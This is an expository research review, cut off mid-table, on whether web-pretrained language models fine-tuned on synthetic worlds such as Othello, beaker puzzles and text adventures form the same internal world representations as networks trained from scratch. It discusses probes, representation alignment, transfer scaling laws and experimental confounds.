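# Fine-tuning web-pretrained language models on synthetic worlds versus training from scratch

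## World representations, training designs and what "the same" means

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Most of its training is next-token prediction. The network receives text split into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining is the first and largest round of this training, usually on text from the web. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a narrower dataset.

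The network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Researchers disagree about what these activations encode. Some hold that next-token prediction teaches a network little more than correlations between tokens. Others expect it to also produce world representations, which are patterns in the activations that encode the current state of whatever the text describes, such as where the pieces stand in a chess game. Encoding that state would make the next token easier to predict.

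This is hard to settle with ordinary text, because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a news article and check the activations against it. Games are much more convenient because a short program can generate millions of legal ones and give the exact position after every move. A game, simulator or rule-governed task with these two properties is a synthetic world.

Much of the clearest evidence for world representations comes from small networks trained only on data from a synthetic world, such as a game. The models people use are first pretrained on web text. It is less clear whether a web-pretrained model trained on the same game data ends up with the same representations, partly because "the same" can mean different things.

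### The Othello result

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The colour of the disc on a square therefore depends on a long history of moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network (eight layers, 512 numbers per token at each layer) from random weights on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square open to play, and nothing in the data indicated that a board existed or that C4 lies next to B4. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games do not explain this, because a network trained without any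 games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Here the property was whether a given square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had error rates above 20% at every layer. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 26.2% on a network with random weights. Even a random network passes along some information about which moves have occurred, so the effect of training the network is the drop from 26.2% to 1.7%.

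A good probe shows that the information is present in the network's activations. To test whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues picked a square, edited the activations until the probe classified the square as a different colour, and ran the rest of the network from the edited activations. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves in the altered position, counting both wrong inclusions and omissions. Over 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, which used positions that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This second set is more persuasive because the network could not have recalled the legal moves from a remembered game.

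The nonlinearity came from the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network for "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. As Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, the rules for a legal move only require knowing which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent, so this coding is more natural for the task. It also made interventions simpler, since adding one vector at each layer changed a square's owner and left 0.10 errors on average.

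A probe can fail because the information is missing or because the researcher chose the wrong labels, and this ambiguity can mislead any comparison between networks. If web pretraining led a network to store the board in yet another way, probes designed around Othello-GPT (the usual name for the original network) would understate what that network encodes.

### Five training designs

Othello-GPT is one of several ways to bring a network and a synthetic world together.

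- From scratch: the network starts from random weights and trains on the synthetic data alone.
- Pretrained, then fine-tuned: the network first learns from web text and then trains further on the synthetic data.
- Pretrained and only probed: researchers take a web-trained model as it is, give it descriptions of some world, and look for that world's state in the activations. No further training of the model takes place.
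- Mixed into pretraining: the synthetic sequences form part of the pretraining corpus, alongside the web text. Li and colleagues proposed something close to this as a stepping stone to natural language: study language models whose training data happened to include game transcripts.
- Before pretraining: the network trains on synthetic data first and reads the web afterwards.

The first three designs fit into a two-by-two comparison that varies the starting weights and whether the model is trained on the synthetic world.

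| Starting weights | No training on the synthetic world | Training on the synthetic world |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Untrained baseline (26.2% probe error in Othello) | From scratch (1.7% probe error in Othello) |
| Web-pretrained | Pretrained and only probed | Pretrained, then fine-tuned |

The original Othello work fills in the top row. The most interesting comparison is between the two right-hand cells, but it is ambiguous on its own. If a fine-tuned network encodes the board accurately, it may have learned the encoding from the game data, or the pretrained network may already have had most of it. Only the lower left cell can distinguish these two explanations. With probe accuracies a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the quantity (d − c) − (b − a) measures whether the synthetic data added more to the pretrained network than to the random one. However, with enough synthetic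 data, both right-hand cells may come close to 100%, which would hide any difference between the starting points.

The two remaining designs change pretraining itself, so they need a different control, a model trained on the same web text without the synthetic data.

An experiment by Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, comes close to the full two-by-two design, although it measured task accuracy rather than representations. They started the language model GPT-2 from either pretrained or random weights, then either trained all of it or froze the main body and trained only the input and output layers and a few small components. On ListOps, a task of evaluating nested operations on lists, pretraining raised the frozen network's accuracy from 38.9% to 46.1%. When every weight was trained, the random start reached 57.6% and the pretrained start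 56.3%. On an image-classification task that presents pictures one pixel at a time, pretraining raised accuracy from 44.2% to 54.7% in the frozen network and from 62.0% to 67.8% in the fully trained one. So full training on the target task can make the benefit of pretraining redundant, but whether it does depends on the task.

### Four senses of "the same representation"

If a network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned one both play legal Othello, saying that they have "the same representation" could mean at least four things.

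In the weakest sense, two networks have the same world representation if the same information can be read out of both, meaning that probes of one type do equally well on each. We learn rather little from this about how either network works. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a network whose activations fall into two parts. One part encodes the world perfectly, but all later computation uses the other, so a probe would succeed even though the encoding has no effect. They also ask whether an equally simple probe could have read the state directly from the raw input. If it could, the network has not learned the representation in any interesting sense, since the data already contained it.

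In a stronger sense, the two networks are the same if they share a geometry, meaning that states close together in one are also close together in the other. They may not share one even if the same information can be read from both. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small networks on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, which appeared in the data only as code numbers. Linear probes could recover the cities' coordinates from most of the networks. Yet a network trained on distances arranged the cities in thread-like strands, one trained on angles in a sheet, and one trained on compass directions in separate clusters.

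Researchers usually test for shared geometry with representation alignment. They feed the same inputs to both networks, collect the activations as matrices X and Y, and find the map that best carries X onto Y. In orthogonal Procrustes alignment, the map is a matrix R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖ subject to RᵀR = I. R can rotate or reflect the activations but cannot stretch them, so a close fit means the two sets of activations have nearly the same shape, even if their axes differ. Researchers then report how similar the aligned vectors are, typically as a cosine, where 1 means two vectors point the same way.

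In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) apply the method within a single network, trained on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled square tokens. The probe directions for the two games had a raw cosine similarity of about 0.03, the level expected by chance. The best rotation raised it to 0.98, so the network had one board geometry in two orientations. However, randomised probe directions scored 0.68 after the same treatment, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has a great deal of freedom to align 192 vectors. Alignment scores of 0.7 or 0.8 are therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding random baseline.

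Other similarity measures can also miss differences between networks. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular one, compares which inputs two networks represent as similar. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers deleted parts of a network's representation. CKA still indicated high similarity to the original after accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent.

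Because similar activations don't guarantee similar behaviour, a third sense of "the same" is the same causal use. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that two deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute the same function with different representations. Researchers test for causal use by intervening on the network. Chawla and colleagues used probe directions fitted to ordinary Othello to edit the board in a variant where trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. These directions steered the network's moves nearly as well as the variant's own, even though the raw similarity between the two sets was only moderate, around 0.67. Interventions also need care because, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs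 a Logic of Inference*, when researchers disable some of a network's attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, so the measured effect includes the reaction of the rest of the network. They also distinguish finding that a component matters from explaining what it does.

In the fourth and strongest sense, both networks run the same algorithm. Showing this requires an account of what the components do and how they fit together. Two networks can be the same in the other three senses and still run different algorithms, as an invented example shows. A lift starts at floor 0 and makes up to eight moves, each "up" or "down". Two eight-layer networks learn to report the floor. Network A works out each floor by adding one to its encoding of the previous floor or subtracting one from it. Network B counts all the ups and downs so far and subtracts the downs from the ups. After up,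 up, up, down, both encode floor 2, and a probe reads it perfectly from either. Both might lay the floors out along a straight line. If an experimenter edits the final encoding to floor 5, both report 5.

An edit earlier in the sequence distinguishes the two networks. Changing the encoding after the second move from floor 2 to floor 4 raises every later floor in network A by two. Network B's later floors stay the same because it recomputes each one from the moves. This difference would matter in fine-tuning. If new data introduced a top floor, 3, where "up" has no effect, network A would need one change to its update step. Network B would be harder to adapt because the counts of moves would no longer determine the floor. Up, up, up, up, down should end on floor 2, and up, up, up, down, up should end on floor 3, but both sequences contain four ups and one down.

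Real networks also differ in this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers a and b modulo 59, so that sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks they compare all place the numbers on circles, with a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) for some frequency w. Some then use the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles and requires multiplying coordinates. A candidate answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right sum. Others use the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. The score is then |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

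The extra factor shows that a network is using the Pizza algorithm. When a and b sit almost opposite each other, their midpoint lies near the centre, where the slices meet, and the score for the right answer shrinks. In one network, after the researchers isolated single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. A probe that reads a and b from the circles would not reveal the difference between the two kinds of network.

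Even here, whether two networks count as "the same" depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. Described this way, they share an algorithm but differ in implementation details.

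For board games, comparisons in the fourth sense are mostly not yet possible, because nobody has worked out the full algorithm of even one network. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, could describe only 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer with short logical rules about the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board becomes readable, which suggests that it uses a shortcut alongside the board representation.

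### Confounds

A network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned web-pretrained model usually differ in more than their starting weights, and any of the other differences could produce a gap in the results.

The amount of synthetic data has a large effect. When Li and colleagues trained the same architecture on about 140,000 human championship games, the rate of illegal predictions was 5.17% and the nonlinear probe error at the seventh layer was 11.4%. Human games also involve strategy, unlike random ones, so data volume may not explain the whole gap. Tokenization matters because a web model's own tokenizer may split "E3" into pieces whose embeddings, the learned vectors for each token, already carry associations from the web. Giving the model a fresh 60-token vocabulary avoids this but discards embeddings that might have helped.

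Model size tends to vary with the choice of which weights to train. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters, while web models often have billions, and fully fine-tuning them takes a lot of compute. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), for instance, trained two of its seven language models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

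Tuning the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, has reversed a published conclusion. An earlier study had reported that frozen pretrained networks matched or beat networks trained from scratch on tasks outside language, but it used a single learning rate for nearly all of its tasks. When Rothermel and colleagues tried a wide range of rates for every condition, the frozen networks did worse than those trained from scratch on all four tasks they tested.

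Chance can also affect how well a network generalizes after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small networks on synthetic questions about city locations, with no web text, varying only the random seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Their final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network on a new task, using questions about cities within one region, and tested it on questions that combined regions. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

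The cause appears to be the networks' representations. Training two poor networks to imitate a good network's internal activations raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27, while training them to imitate its outputs left them near 0.07. Few groups can afford to pretrain a web model several times, so most comparisons have one pretrained network for each architecture. If seeds matter as much at that scale, a difference between the rows of the two-by-two table could come from the seed of a single pretraining run as easily as from web pretraining itself.

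## Othello: seven language models with and without pretraining

Yuan and Søgaard repeated the Othello experiment with seven architectures, training each on Othello games both from its web-pretrained weights and from scratch. Their results fill both right-hand cells of the two-by-two table, at least for one measurement, the rate of illegal moves.

Four of the seven models generate text from left to right: OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's LLaMA-2, Mistral AI's Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The other three, Meta's BART and Google's T5 and Flan-T5, have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Flan-T5 is T5 with extra training on tasks phrased as instructions.

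### Games as sentences of 60 words

The training data came from two collections, one of 132,588 championship games and one of about 23.8 million synthetic games. As with Othello-GPT, each move is one word from a vocabulary of 60.

A pretrained model therefore benefits little from what it learned on the web about strings such as "E3". Any help from pretraining must come mostly from the inner layers, which might already contain general mechanisms for looking back at earlier tokens and combining them.

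Yuan and Søgaard used two tests. In the one-move test, the model receives the first part of a game and predicts the next move, and the error rate is the share of predictions that are illegal. In the two-move test, it predicts the next two moves. The second move must be legal on the board after the first, which often flips several discs, so a model that has only learned which moves tend to follow a familiar opening should do worse on this test.

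### Illegal moves with little data and with a lot

On the synthetic games, the effect of pretraining depended on the model and on the amount of data.

| Model | Synthetic games | Illegal moves, from scratch | Illegal moves, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2,000 | 49.2% | 74.4% |
| Mistral | 2,000 | 48.2% | 33.8% |
| Flan-T5 | 200,000 | 21.2% | 45.0% |
| All seven | about 23.8 million | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

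In the original Othello-GPT work, an untrained network chose an illegal move about 93% of the time. After training on 2,000 games, the pretrained GPT-2 did only a little better than that, while the same architecture without pretraining already played legally about half the time. The gap was similar for Flan-T5 with a hundred times as much data. For Mistral, pretraining instead lowered the error rate by 14 percentage points. On the full dataset, every version of every model learned the rules almost perfectly.

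Yuan and Søgaard conclude that knowledge of language sometimes hinders a model in learning the game, which is a reasonable reading of the GPT-2 and Flan-T5 rows. A possible explanation is that the inner layers of a pretrained model work on vectors for English words, and the 60 new symbols probably produce quite different vectors. Early training may then have to undo some of the old processing before the model can learn Othello, a step that isn't needed when training starts from random weights.

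The learning rate could also explain a gap after 2,000 games. Pretrained and random weights often need different learning rates, and Rothermel and colleagues showed that a poor choice can reverse the ranking of the two. The gap could therefore reflect how fast each network moved away from its starting point under one particular schedule. The row for the full dataset fits both explanations, since enough training would overcome a bad schedule as well as unhelpful linguistic habits.

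### Single runs

Yuan and Søgaard report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is hard to say how much of each gap is due to chance. In a follow-up, *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained several networks three times each on human games from the website eOthello, which gives some idea of the variation between runs. One of the networks was Othello-GPT, which uses the GPT-2 architecture and here started from random weights.

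After 1,000 games, an average of 20.8% of Othello-GPT's predicted moves were legal, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points across the three runs. After 3,000 games the average was 62.1%, but the standard deviation had risen to 15.1 points. It was 19.8 points after 10,000 games and 2.6 after 20,000. Apparently some runs learned much of the game earlier than others.

With a spread of 15 to 20 points, two runs of the same network could easily end up 25 points apart, which is the size of the GPT-2 gap in the table above. The 2,000 games used here are also close to the range where the runs diverged. The comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues used human games, and the other text-only architecture they tested was far more stable. Still, the GPT-2 row alone is weak evidence that pretraining did any harm. Flan-T5 also did worse with pretraining, which makes the harm more believable,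 but that result also comes from a single pair of runs.

### What LoRA does to a network without pretraining

The Mistral exception is also problematic because Yuan and Søgaard trained only Mistral and LLaMA-2 with LoRA. With LoRA, the network uses W + BA in place of each frozen weight matrix W, where B and A are small trained matrices.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, a typical setting used here for illustration, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% as many as W contains. The product BA can change W in at most eight directions.

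Training small corrections to the frozen weights W is often enough for a pretrained model, because W is already useful and needs only small changes. Without pretraining, W keeps its random initial values. The model that Yuan and Søgaard list as a non-pretrained Mistral is therefore a frozen random network with small trained corrections, not a Mistral trained from scratch. In the two-by-two experiment by Rothermel and colleagues, pretraining gave its clearest advantage when the main body of the network was frozen, as it is here.

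So pretraining may have helped Mistral because Mistral is large, because its pretraining was better, or because LoRA limited the random version. Training every weight from both starting points would distinguish these explanations. Still, even the random networks trained with LoRA got below 0.1% illegal moves on the full dataset. With millions of games, small corrections to a large random network are evidently enough for legal play.

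### The transfer law

Othello does not fit easily with a well-known result on how much pretraining helps. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained transformers of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they asked how much Python a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss (the average penalty for giving low probability to the actual next token).

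The additional data that the scratch network would have needed is the effective data transferred, D_T. When fine-tuning data was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

- D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, in characters of Python.
- N is the number of parameters in the network, leaving out the embeddings.
- α sets how quickly the transferred data grows with the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues treat it as a measure of the distance between the two kinds of data, with smaller values meaning closer.
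- β sets how quickly it grows with the size of the network.
- k is a constant that sets the overall scale.

For transfer from text to Python they found k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Take a network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python. Then (300,000)^0.18 is about 9.7 and (40,000,000)^0.38 is about 774, so D_T is roughly 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or 142 million characters. Pretraining was worth about 475 times the data the network actually saw in fine-tuning. (On the measured curves for this very case, Hernandez and colleagues read off a factor of about 1,000, so the formula is good to within a factor of two or so here.)

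With ten times as much Python, D_T grows only by a factor of 10^0.18, or about 1.5, so it falls from 475 times the fine-tuning data to about 72 times. The relative value of pretraining therefore shrinks as the fine-tuning data grows. Larger networks also benefit more from pretraining. A tenfold increase in N raises D_T by a factor of about 2.4, roughly the same as a hundredfold increase in D_F.

The kind of pretraining also matters. When half of the pretraining data was code in languages other than Python, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the same example, these values give about 545 million characters, nearly four times as many as with pretraining on text alone.

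The formula holds only for scarce data, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most 10% of the data a network of that size needs to reach 99% of its best possible performance. They found that pretraining could hurt performance when data was abundant. Their smallest networks, with about a million parameters, performed worse with pretraining than when trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data needed to reach the 99% mark. They call this ossification, the idea that pretraining leaves the weights unable to adapt well, so the network has trouble recovering however much new data it gets. They did not test whether better tuning would have prevented this, and they allow that large models may behave differently.

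### Where Othello departs from it

If transfer to Othello worked as it does for Python, the pretrained networks should have had a huge advantage at 2,000 games. As a crude illustration, if each move counts as one character, 2,000 games of 60 moves make 120,000 characters. For a network with 85 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, the Python constants then give a D_T of about 160 million moves, or 2.7 million games. The pretrained GPT-2 should therefore have played like a scratch network trained on over a thousand times as many games, but it played worse than one trained on the same 2,000.

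In terms of the law, pretraining subtracted data, which would make D_T negative. The formula can't express this, because k, D_F and N are all positive and so D_T must be too. Ossification doesn't explain the harm either. It limits how well a network ends up performing when data is plentiful, whereas the harm in Othello appeared when data was scarce and was gone by 23.8 million games. Pretraining could still have left a small lasting handicap that illegal-move rates are too coarse to reveal, since all rates below 0.1% look alike. Comparing the losses would be more sensitive.

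Mistral's result at 2,000 games has the sign the law predicts, and a larger network should gain more, but LoRA makes this row hard to use as support for the law.

Part of the disagreement may come from the measure. Hernandez and colleagues compared losses, which depend on the probability of every token, while an illegal-move rate depends only on the move a network picks. The rest probably comes from how much the fine-tuning data differs from the pretraining data. Python files contain English in their comments and variable names, and the networks in the Python experiments kept the same tokenizer for pretraining and fine-tuning. Othello moves are written in their own 60-word vocabulary, which shares no words with web text. Hernandez and colleagues note that they measured transfer only to Python, and say it is unclear whether other pairs of datasets would follow a power law.

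Their experiments also kept the amount of pretraining data fixed. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula, which includes the amount of pretraining data and a term called the transfer gap. This term determines how efficient fine-tuning is as pretraining data grows without limit. The gap could be large for two very different kinds of data, in which case pretraining on more web text would do little to improve a model's performance on Othello.

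### BERT, with three runs per condition

Chen and colleagues compare the two starting points more cleanly. They trained BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words, on eOthello games from either random weights or the public pretrained weights, with three seeds per condition. They scored whether its predicted moves were legal and whether they exactly matched the human player's moves.

| Games | Legal, from scratch | Legal, pretrained | Exact match, from scratch | Exact match, pretrained |
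|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 88.9% | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| 3,000 | 90.5% | 90.6% | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| 5,000 | 90.8% | 91.4% | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 10,000 | 91.8% | 91.7% | 33.8% | 34.3% |
| 20,000 | 92.9% | 92.4% | 39.3% | 37.4% |

Pretraining made no real difference to legality. The gaps are at most 0.6 points, about the size of the standard deviations across seeds. Chen and colleagues conclude that pretraining on language does not consistently help, which they see as agreeing with Yuan and Søgaard. The result agrees with the weaker version of that earlier finding, that web text is of little use for learning the rules, but does not support the stronger version, that it hinders learning them.

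The pattern is different for the exact matches. At 1,000 games, the pretrained BERT leads by 5.6 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 in either condition. The lead then shrinks, and by 20,000 games the scratch version is slightly ahead, although the pretrained runs vary so much at that size (2.1 points) that this reversal may be noise. The transfer law describes the same pattern, in which pretraining helps a lot when data is scarce and less as the data grows.

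It is not obvious why pretraining should help a network imitate people but not help it follow the rules. One guess is that human games repeat popular openings, so a network can get exact matches by learning common sequences, without tracking the board. A language model's earlier training might well help it learn such sequences quickly. If so, the transfer in this experiment would have little to do with world representations.

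Pretraining did help when the input resembled the pretraining data. Chen and colleagues also trained an image network, ResNet-18, to predict moves from pictures of the board. Starting from weights pretrained on images raised its share of legal moves from 62.4% to 73.1% with 1,000 games and from 87.2% to 92.7% with 20,000. Pictures of the board share edges, colours and shapes with the pretraining images, so the network's early layers remain useful, whereas BERT's pretraining text had no similar overlap with its Othello input.

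### Aligning the networks' activations

These results all concern which moves the models choose. Yuan and Søgaard used two versions of representation alignment to compare what the networks encode.

The first version is Procrustes alignment, which is supervised because it uses pairs of vectors, one from each network, produced by the same input. The second version is adversarial and does not use these pairs. It trains a map from the first network's activations into the second network's space, together with a small classifier, called a discriminator, that labels each vector as either mapped from the first network or produced by the second. The discriminator is trained to label vectors more accurately, while the map is trained to make it less accurate. When the discriminator does no better than chance, the two sets of vectors have the same overall distribution. Researchers can then check whether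 vectors for the same input are near each other, even though training never paired them.

Success with the adversarial version is more impressive because its map is fitted using only the shapes of the two sets of vectors. A map fitted to known pairs can force some agreement even between quite different sets.

In their abstract, Yuan and Søgaard report "up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding" and a high similarity between the board features of different models. The highest score in their table of alignment results is 97.2, so the 99% must refer to some other quantity or be a mistake. The difference is too small to change the argument, but 97.2 is the safer figure to cite.

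A more serious limitation is that Yuan and Søgaard aligned only the networks without pretraining, trained on 20,000 games. The similarity scores show that different architectures, starting from random weights and trained on the same games, arrive at similar activations. They don't show whether a pretrained GPT-2 and a GPT-2 trained from scratch do so, and Yuan and Søgaard therefore compare pretrained and scratch models by their behaviour alone. The high scores are not evidence that web-pretrained models converge on the same Othello board as Othello-GPT, because nobody measured this.

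Even the scratch networks' scores are hard to interpret, partly because it is unclear how well these networks had learned the game. Flan-T5 without pretraining still made 21.2% illegal moves after training on 200,000 synthetic games, so a network trained on a tenth as many may have learned the rules only roughly. Chen and colleagues, who used both kinds of alignment, found that the similarity between models increases with training data, so networks with more training might well agree better.

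Another limitation is that Yuan and Søgaard report no control scores for networks with random weights. The random baseline of Chawla and colleagues comes from too different a set-up to replace them. A score of 97.2 is probably well above a random baseline, but the lower scores in the table are much harder to judge without one.

It is also unclear how much of the shared structure represents the board. Two networks could align well because both encode the latest move and the number of moves played, which are prominent features of any game and don't require tracking flipped discs. Probing each network for the board state, or intervening on it, would settle this.

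### Probing the board after fine-tuning

The missing experiment would train all the weights of one architecture on the same Othello games, from both pretrained and random starts with several seeds each, and probe both sets of models for the board state at every data size. Work on Othello representations has mostly addressed other questions. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for instance, examines the original Othello-GPT.

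Such an experiment would have to report more than raw probe accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each probe score with a floor, the score predicted from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the score predicted from the full input. The normalised score is (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor). In Othello the list of moves determines the board completely, so the ceiling is 100%. Suppose that simple features, such as whether anyone has played on a square, gave 75% accuracy, and that probes reached 95% on the scratch network and 90% on the pretrained one. The raw scores would differ by only 5 percentage points, but the normalised scores would be 80% for the scratch network and 60% for the pretrained one.

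The illegal-move rates cannot replace these probes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes networks that were trained on Othello and played legal moves nearly 100% of the time. They were then fine-tuned on small sets of randomly generated outputs to test how they extrapolated. A network that relies on the board should treat two move sequences alike if they lead to the same position. These networks did this poorly, and worse than on a simpler synthetic world from the same study. So seven models with illegal-move rates below 0.1% may still differ in how much the board shapes what they learn next.

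Experiments on other synthetic worlds have examined the internals of web-pretrained models after further training. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small Qwen and Llama models on noughts and crosses, using reinforcement learning that rewarded legal or optimal moves. The trained models found the best move 27% to 76% of the time, while the original models did so at most 8% of the time when forced into the same answer format. Yet Nagar and Tan conclude that training only changed which features dominated the activations, without adding or removing information about the game's concepts.

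At a middle layer of the best model, boards originally separated mainly by whose turn it was, but by the end of training they separated mainly by how far the game had progressed. A statistic for how cleanly the groups separate fell from 5,285 to 316 for turn and rose from 274 to 2,330 for game progress. Nagar and Tan computed it on a two-dimensional map of the activations, which distorts distances, so the numbers are only a rough guide. The bigger difference from Othello is that their prompts contained the board, so the models did not have to infer it from a list of moves. This makes it less surprising that training added nothing.

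*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) comes closer to the Othello setting. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-9B with LoRA, using three seeds, on plans for two simulated tasks. In one, Blocksworld, an arm rearranges stacks of blocks. The prompt gives the starting position and the goal, and the model writes a list of actions, so the positions in between never appear in the text.

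Linear probes predicted almost perfectly whether a proposed next action was valid, but were uneven at reading the state itself. They detected whether the arm was empty, but did badly on which block sat on which other block, arguably the core of the state. Emami and colleagues call this partial recovery, and note that the easier properties had more balanced labels, so some of the unevenness may come from the probes.

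Here too, the model's behaviour did not fully match what probes found in its representations. After fine-tuning on optimal plans, the model wrote valid Blocksworld plans essentially every time, and the probes for valid actions still worked almost perfectly. But it ranked every valid next action above every invalid one by probability in only 9% of test plans, compared with 80% after fine-tuning on random sequences of valid actions. Validity probes would make these two models look the same, even though their output probabilities are very different.

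Emami and colleagues also trained a GPT-2-sized network from scratch on the same data, and it struggled to reach a reasonable level. This looks like the large benefit from pretraining that the transfer law describes for small datasets, in a task where the states and actions are written as text. However, Gemma is many times larger than that network, and Llama 3, which was also pretrained on web data, struggled on this data too. The network trained from scratch never planned well enough to make a probe comparison with Gemma worthwhile.

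## Beakers and text adventures: a four-way comparison in BART and T5

A year before Othello-GPT, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) probed networks in all four cells of the two-by-two table. It used small versions of BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million), two of the model families in the Othello comparison. Pretraining helped a great deal in these experiments, but it is less clear what it helped with.

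### Two worlds described in English

Alchemy is a world of seven beakers containing coloured liquids. Long, Pasupat and Liang introduced it in *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections* (2016). They generated random sequences of five actions (pouring, draining or mixing) and paid crowd workers to describe each change. The workers chose their own words, so some instructions are as short as "mix" or "throw the rest out". Li, Nye and Andreas added a fixed-form description of the starting contents and trained each network to predict the next instruction. They used 3,657 sequences for training and 245 for testing.

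The second world comes from *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), an engine that generates text adventure games. The player types commands such as "open chest" and the game replies with a description of what happens. The training data were 4,000 transcripts from 79 generated worlds, which had the same rooms but different arrangements of objects. One simulated player always made the right moves, and two others mixed in random ones. Here the networks learned to predict both the commands and the replies.

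The text in Alchemy determines what every beaker contains, but the text in TextWorld leaves some facts open, because the player sees only part of the world and can't tell what is in a closed chest. A proposition such as "the chest is locked" can therefore be true, false or unknown. Li, Nye and Andreas trained a separate BART model to predict the facts from the transcripts, and labelled a proposition unknown where its prediction was uncertain.

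### From instructions to beaker contents

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, give an example with three beakers. Beaker 1 holds one unit of green liquid, beaker 2 holds two units of red, and beaker 3 holds three units of red. The instructions are to pour the last red beaker into beaker 1, and then to mix. The last red beaker is beaker 3, so it ends up empty, and beaker 1 now holds one green unit and three red ones. Mixing turns these into four units of brown. Beaker 2 doesn't change, so the final state is 4 brown, 2 red, empty.

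A probe has to get this state from the activations of the encoder. BART and T5 encoders process the whole input at once, and each token's vector can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The vectors for "the first beaker has 1 green" can therefore reflect the pouring and mixing that come afterwards. Li, Nye and Andreas average these vectors into a single vector h. They also run every possible answer, such as "the first beaker has 4 brown", through the same encoder and average its vectors into e. The probe gives each answer the score

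e · (Wh + u)

and picks the highest. Only the matrix W and the vector u are trained. For TextWorld, a similar probe averages all mentions of the objects in a proposition and gives separate scores for true, false and unknown.

### Whole states and single beakers

The table shows the percentage of states, and the percentage of single entities, for which the probe got every proposition right. An entity is a beaker in Alchemy and an object or pair of objects in TextWorld.

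| Network or guess | Alchemy, whole states | Alchemy, single beakers | TextWorld, whole states | TextWorld, single entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 14.3 | 75.5 | 53.8 | 96.9 |
| T5, pretrained only | 4.3 | 74.1 | 38.9 | 94.3 |
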